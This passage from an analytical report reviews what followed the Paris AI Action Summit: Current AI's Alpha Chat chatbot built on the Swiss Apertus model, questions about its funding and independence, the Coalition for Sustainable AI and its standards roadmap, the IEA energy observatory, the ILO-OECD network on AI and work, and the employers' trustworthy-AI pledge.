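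Alpha Chat is a chatbot that Current AI launched in Geneva in July 2026. Ten organisations, including Hugging Face, Mozilla and the MIT Media Lab, built it in seven weeks, each contributing a component such as safety tools or computing power. It uses Apertus, a language model that two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot* explains that Current AI chose Apertus after an independent evaluation of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The evaluation covered the origin of the data, openness, governance and ability in many languages. The Swiss developers have published the training data and methods as well as the model, which few commercial developers do.

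Several of the chatbot's features are the opposite of what a company that earned money from attention would want. Alpha Chat does not present itself as a person or encourage users to keep talking. It shows them how much time and energy they have used, lets them delete all their data with one click, and has a view that shows each tool as the system uses it. These modest ideas are a concrete example of what "public interest" could mean in a product, which the launch release left vague.

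EPFL calls Alpha Chat an experimental prototype, while Bdeir calls it "a working product". EPFL's description seems closer, because the chatbot is the first milestone of a twelve-month project called AI Potluck. AI Potluck's *Make AI Yours* has since introduced a second version, Alpha v0.2. Neither EPFL nor The Next Web reports how many people use the chatbot.

Seven weeks is fast, and Bdeir takes the speed as proof of what open-source groups can do together. It was possible because Swiss institutions had already done the expensive part, training Apertus, before Current AI chose it. Current AI added coordination, an interface and some rules about how a chatbot should behave. That may well be the right role for an organisation of its size, and it is quite close to the declaration's original idea of joining up scattered projects.

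Current AI has also agreed with Sakana AI to build a shared open stack, the full set of components from computing to application, for Japanese and for communities in the global South that the big models serve poorly. As of July 2026, the agreement had not led to a product.

### Praise from friends

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said at the summit that the launch of Current AI was "an important contribution" to building AI capacity around the world, Computer Weekly reported. Mike Bracken, a founding partner of the consultancy Public Digital, called it a "really strong outcome". He said there were plenty of ethics committees and think tanks, but no public institution that acted globally to create AI for general use. He stressed that Current AI already had funding and that people were "putting their hands in their pockets".

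Partnership on AI's *AI Action Summit* also welcomed the new body and expressed hope that coordinated work on open datasets, smaller models and accountability would help society benefit from AI. This praise is less independent than it looks, because the post's author sat on the summit's steering committee and Partnership on AI's *Our Team* lists Tisné among the directors, along with people from the Ford Foundation and Google DeepMind. These ties don't make the praise insincere, but AlgorithmWatch's welcome should carry more weight because it came from campaigners who disliked most of the summit.

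All of these people were judging what Current AI had promised. Bracken's point about hands and pockets, in particular, was premature because the money that week consisted of pledges.

### Is it big enough, and independent enough?

Doubts about scale arose on the first day. Launch coverage reposted by The Living Library contrasted the "relatively modest sums" with American plans to invest $500 billion. The backers replied that Current AI was not focused on computing power, so a smaller budget could still make a difference in areas such as healthcare. This is a good answer for a funder of datasets, since a few million dollars can pay for many recordings of a language that companies have neglected. It is less convincing for an organisation that wants to offer everything from chips to apps, because its rivals spend billions and, as The Next Web pointed out, some give their models away to win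 market share.

When The Next Web brought up the size of the first grants, Bdeir said, "Scale is not always the measure. That is the Big Tech paradigm." She is right about the individual projects, since an offline tool for one Amazonian territory succeeds if people there use it and keep control of their data. But Current AI itself emphasized scale when it announced $400 million, set a target of $2.5 billion and offered an alternative for everyone. Small grants may be wise, but their size does not explain why the first ones took sixteen months. The delay was probably due to the long search for a chief executive.

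The other doubt is about the donors, because Google sells the kind of AI that Current AI is meant to be an alternative to, and Salesforce also sells AI products. The eleven business figures who endorsed the launch included Mistral's Arthur Mensch and Fidji Simo, who ran Instacart and sat on the board of OpenAI. Four of the eleven led organisations based in Paris, which slightly supports the trade-fair charge even here. Two of the supporting companies later became collaborators, Hugging Face on Alpha Chat and Sakana AI on the Japanese project.

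Bdeir argues that the backers are "not investors, they're funders", so they have no return to protect. That removes one kind of pressure, but Google could still lose interest or prefer harmless projects to ones that threaten its business. Without a published breakdown of the $400 million, outsiders can't tell how much its departure would hurt. The projects chosen so far show little sign of interference. Alpha Chat runs on a Swiss public model rather than one of Google's, and a company trying to protect itself would be unlikely to start by funding audit tools. The harder test will come if one of those tools finds fault with a funder's product.

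American foundations have shown with Humanity AI that they can pool money without a meeting of heads of state, and they would probably have financed some open datasets without the summit. But France seems unlikely to have contributed its €100 million in February 2025 if it had not been hosting the summit, because it needed something to announce there and its own envoy had designed the body that would receive the money.

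## The sustainability coalition and the work observatories

France started the Coalition for Sustainable AI with the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for digital technologies, and launched it on the second day of the summit. In its slides for newcomers from about April 2026, the coalition describes itself as an "informal network". It has no legal identity, requires no financial commitment and, unlike Current AI, did not need to raise money.

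### Joining the coalition

The Coalition for Sustainable AI admits companies, associations and research institutes as "members", and governments and international organisations as "supporters". According to its founding document, issued in February 2025, members contribute to joint projects or start their own. Supporters can also lead projects, but their main role is to publicise them and keep the subject on the agenda at climate conferences and later AI summits. An organisation joins by filling in an online form or sending an email, and its logo then appears on the website. By June 2026, the coalition's *Members & Supporters* page showed the logos of organisations including Nvidia, TotalEnergies, a preparatory school in South Korea and a faculty of tourism in Slovenia.

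The French government did the early work, and a secretariat drawn from UN bodies and national governments was to continue it under CODES, a UN-led coalition on digital sustainability founded in 2021. The secretariat's main job is to list projects and participants and to find events where members can present their work. Neither the founding document nor the slides give a budget or staff numbers.

Everyone who joins endorses a one-page "shared vision". The signatories want AI to help with climate and nature, and accept that its own footprint could undermine climate goals if nobody checks it. They name five areas for further work:

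- standard methods for measuring AI's environmental impact
- assessment over the whole life cycle, from mining to electronic waste
- reporting and disclosure by companies
- research into algorithms that need less computing and data
- infrastructure and software in line with global environmental commitments

The vision contains no target, reporting duty or sanction. The item on disclosure comes closest to a reporting duty. In it, the signatories write that mechanisms "should be established for companies to transparently report" their products' impact, but they don't say who should establish these mechanisms, and they don't promise to use them. A company could comply fully with the vision without publishing how much electricity its models consume. According to the Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Join the Coalition* page, members don't have to support the projects that the coalition promotes.

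In the questions and answers at the end of the founding document, the organisers explained that a summit initiative could be a call to action, a community that shares science and standards, or "practical commitments where consensus is more robust". They chose a community for the environment but company commitments for work, which suggests that they asked for so little on the environment because they did not expect firms to accept similar commitments on energy.

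### How many joined, and who stayed away

The French Ministry of Ecological Transition and UNEP published different versions of the press release *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025). The ministry's version gives 91 partners and ten countries, while UNEP's gives more than 100 partners and eleven countries. Both give 37 technology companies.

The most likely explanation is that the list was still growing. *Norway joins international coalition for sustainable AI* (2025), which the Norwegian Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance published on the day of the launch, names only nine countries. The French environment minister, Agnès Pannier-Runacher, speaks of more than 80 members in the French version and more than 90 in UNEP's. UNEP does not name its eleventh country, but it was probably Cyprus, India or Italy, which are listed alongside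 the French ministry's ten in Data Center Dynamics' *Data center operators, suppliers and chip designers form Coalition for Sustainable AI*.

The number of technology companies is less certain than the agreement between the two releases implies. The French Ministry of Ecological Transition names 39 corporations, including the cosmetics firm L'Oréal and the insurer Generali. Its 91 "partners" also include the governments and UN bodies. The categories in its press kit, *Lancement d'une coalition mondiale pour une intelligence artificielle durable* (2025), add up to 92, or to 91 without CODES, which UNEP and the ITU help to lead anyway.

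By the spring of 2026 the coalition had about 220 members and 23 supporters. Britain has been a supporter from the start, although it refused to sign the declaration. According to HCAMag, a British spokesperson said the sustainability and cybersecurity agreements signed in Paris showed that Britain would keep working closely with international partners. The US and Chinese governments are not part of the coalition, but the Chinese company Baidu is a member.

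The missing companies are a bigger problem. The day after the launch, Panettieri (2025) pointed out in *Coalition for Sustainable AI Shows Promise* that OpenAI, Anthropic and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft were not on the list. Norway's ministry had named Microsoft among those expressing support, so there may have been talks that ended without the company joining. In June 2026 none of the five companies was listed by name, although a local group of Google developers was. The coalition can learn a good deal from chip designers and data-centre operators, but it lacks the firms whose electricity use people most want to know about.

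### What the coalition has produced

The coalition and its partners have been fairly busy, especially around conferences.

| Date | Output |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Position paper by 36 partners on the obstacles to greener AI; first roadmap for standards; Frugal AI Challenge, a hackathon with more than 60 teams |
| June 2025 | Group on AI for oceans and coasts, launched at the UN Ocean Conference |
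| November and December 2025 | Appearances at the COP30 climate conference and the UN Environment Assembly |
| January 2026 | Tideline, a programme for start-ups that work on oceans |
| February 2026 | Second version of the roadmap |
| July 2026 | Planned date for the results of the Resilient AI Challenge, a contest in shrinking models to save energy |
| Second half of 2026 | Planned guide to buying sustainable AI for public bodies |

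The coalition's website also lists projects run by others. According to the slides, 41 use AI for environmental purposes and 25 try to reduce AI's own footprint. Companies can more easily support the first kind because it usually means selling more AI.

The roadmap is the most substantial item in the table. It is meant to stop the main standards bodies, ISO, the ITU and the engineers' association IEEE, from developing methods that contradict each other. The second version, the Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Standardization for AI Environmental Sustainability* (2026), proposes that an assessment cover at least greenhouse gases, energy, water and raw materials. It should count both the training and later use of a model, and take into account any earlier models it was built from. A company could then report a yearly total for its accounts and a figure per unit of work, such as per token, the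 fragment of text that a language model processes. Customers could use the per-unit figure to compare systems.

Hardware complicates this because one server often runs many systems. The experts suggest splitting the footprint of making and scrapping a server according to how long each system uses it. A model that occupied a server for a tenth of the server's working life would be assigned a tenth of that footprint. They admit that other impacts are harder to assign, such as those of failed training runs.

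The roadmap is careful work on a real problem, since companies' figures mean little if each firm measures something different. But it is only a plan for writing standards, and the experts concede that companies may ignore even finished standards because of cost, reluctance or a lack of enforcement. The effort began before the summit, at UNESCO's headquarters on 10 October 2024. The French environment ministry led it and had the first version ready for Paris, so the summit probably explains the speed of the work and the attendance, but not the idea.

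A measurement method will take longer. The coalition is promoting a project by the Swiss firm Resilio to assess generative AI over its life cycle, using up to 16 environmental indicators, in time for the 2027 AI summit in Switzerland. In spring 2026, Resilio had confirmed one participant among the companies in its slides, the cloud provider Exoscale, and was still in discussions with the rest.

### The energy observatory

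The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy policy, runs a separate project that may prove more useful than the coalition's own. At the summit it announced an observatory on energy, AI and data centres, to launch on 10 April 2025. According to the French ministry's press kit, the agency would use a published method to estimate how much electricity data centres and AI models use in each region. It would also collect case studies of AI in the energy sector, for example in managing power grids, and follow new technologies, such as materials for storing energy.

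The observatory was running by the spring of 2026. The coalition's slides link to it as an online data tool on the IEA's website, with a section on AI for energy, and present it as a reference in its field. Unlike the coalition, it has an established agency responsible for keeping it up to date.

The organisers counted the observatory as a result of the summit, and the declaration's signatories welcomed it. This may give the summit too much credit. Though it gave the IEA a deadline and an audience, the agency would very likely have published such figures anyway, because it routinely tracks electricity demand and data centres had become too large a part of that demand to ignore.

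### Greener AI, and much more of it

Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch thought that Paris had brought the sustainability of AI into international politics and that the debate was "there to stay". But in the same article they dismissed the coalition, which they expected would "merely feign resolve in the face of the climate crisis". AlgorithmWatch declined to join it and instead backed a separate alliance of more than 100 civil society organisations.

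Their prediction has held up so far, at least at AI summits. A working group on resilience, innovation and efficiency at the New Delhi summit produced voluntary principles that encourage governments to buy energy-efficient systems. Climate diplomacy has been slower. *People, planet, progress*, a post published on the OECD's AI website before the New Delhi summit, still discussed what might happen "if AI were on the climate agenda", and treated compulsory disclosure of emissions as a possible result.

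The harder objection is that Macron used the same summit to promote a large expansion of data centres, advertising French electricity with the slogan "plug, baby, plug". Müller and Spielkamp complained that "clean" nuclear power had become a reason not to worry about how much energy AI used. Nuclear power answers part of the complaint, because a data centre in France should cause lower emissions than one that runs on gas. But it doesn't reduce the demand for water and metals or the amount of electronic waste, all of which appear in the coalition's own vision.

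The French environment ministry seems to have understood the tension. Its position paper, prepared with the research institute Inria, listed five challenges, one of which was to develop smaller, specialised systems and so limit the race towards ever larger models. That aim is hard to reconcile with a plan for campuses of about a gigawatt. Better efficiency may not help much either, because cheaper computing encourages people to use more of it. The roadmap's experts discuss this "rebound effect", but they ask companies that cannot quantify it only to assess it in words. The coalition may make AI's footprint easier to compare, but nothing in its terms would lead a member to build fewer data centres.

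### A network to study AI and jobs

Vance told the summit that AI "will never replace human beings" and that industry leaders who worried about replacing workers missed the point. He said AI would make people more productive. Gilbert Houngbo, head of the International Labour Organization (ILO), expected some jobs to disappear but said that AI would probably create more than it destroyed, according to the ILO. Dawn's *Paris summit grapples with real-world impact of AI* (2025) reported that he was more concerned about AI widening the gap between women and men than about immediate mass unemployment.

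Houngbo's forecast allows for many people losing their jobs as long as others find new ones, while Vance's, taken literally, does not. Choosing between them requires comparable evidence from several countries, which was roughly what the network of observatories was meant to provide. The declaration's signatories recognise the need to enhance "shared knowledge on the impacts of AI in the job market" by creating such a network, "to better anticipate AI implications for workplaces, training, and education".

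*AI@Work Labs* (Kumar, 2026), a report from Inria, gives the network's full name as the Collaborative Network of AI Observatories on the Future of Work. The ILO and the OECD operate it as a voluntary platform for publicly funded observatories, companies and non-profits, which are supposed to align their methods so that others can compare their results.

Much of what it connects is older than the summit, whose possible contribution was coordination. The French Ministry of Labour's *L'IA & le monde du travail* (2025), the programme of a conference on the summit's first day, included talks on a German government observatory, a British-led survey of workers in several countries, and LaborIA, a laboratory that Inria and the ministry opened in 2021.

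A year later, on 11 February 2026, the French government held a follow-up conference. *L'IA & le monde du travail* (2026), the programme published by the French Social Ministries, set aside almost two hours for the network. An ILO official was to review its first year, and speakers from Germany, Britain, Italy, Brazil and France were to present their observatories' findings. The French trade union confederation Force Ouvrière confirmed that the conference took place, but web searches turn up no ILO or OECD page about the network and no publication in its name. The programme also included ILO and OECD studies of personnel management and of generative AI in small firms, but these were the organisations' own work, not the network's.

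AI@Work Labs, a smaller group within the network, has published some work. It links five research centres: LaborIA, the Institute for the Future of Work in Britain, Obvia in Quebec, the AI Institute of a national computing laboratory in Brazil, and a laboratory at the research institute NASK in Poland. They study particular workplaces and try to include the views of employees who are not managers, whereas the larger network relies more on statistics. According to the 2026 programme, the summit created this group, but Kumar dates the labs' involvement from February 2024, a year before the summit.

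Kumar's report, dated January 2026, reviews research published since 2021 and surveys the five labs about their own priorities, so it is closer to a research plan than a set of findings about workers. The review shows that many studies measure individual employees' stress, trust or satisfaction at a single moment, while few follow people long enough to see how their jobs change. The labs could fill that gap, but that would take years and steady funding.

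### The employers' pledge

Employers also made promises in Paris through the French Ministry of Labour's *Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work* (2025), which commits companies to six objectives: dialogue with workers' representatives, training, health and safety, non-discrimination, privacy, and sharing the benefits of AI fairly. In its more demanding provisions, signatories agree to promote collective bargaining over the introduction of AI and to require their AI suppliers to respect labour standards, including living wages, for the people who label and prepare data.

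The pledge also has a timetable, unlike the declaration. Companies promise to measure their progress, and an international working group was to propose a short list of indicators by September 2025. Companies' first self-assessments could then go into a joint report for the 2026 G7 summit in France. Each company would judge its own conduct, and the pledge sets no penalty for breaking it.

UNI Global Union's *Trustworthy AI pledge shows employer support for collective bargaining* (2025) says that more than 70 employers signed the pledge. UNI is an international federation of service workers' unions. The ministry's copy has the placeholder "here, logos of companies and organisations" where the employers' names should be. KPMG France's *Pour une IA digne de confiance dans le monde du travail* announced that the accounting firm was joining 29 signatories from Impact AI, a business network. Searches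 in English and French turn up no complete list of signatories, no indicators and no progress report. The G7 papers from Evian may contain the self-assessments. The programme for the February 2026 conference does not mention the pledge, although several companies were due to speak there about responsible AI.

This matters because a worker or union can't hold an employer to a promise without knowing whether the employer made it. UNI's general secretary, Christy Hoffman, welcomed the pledge in 2025 but said it was no replacement for regulation. Force Ouvrière was blunter a year later, asking in the subtitle of its *Sommet mondial sur l'IA en France* whether there would finally be some action. The union pointed to growing numbers of announced job cuts and called for a French law and an EU directive on AI at work.
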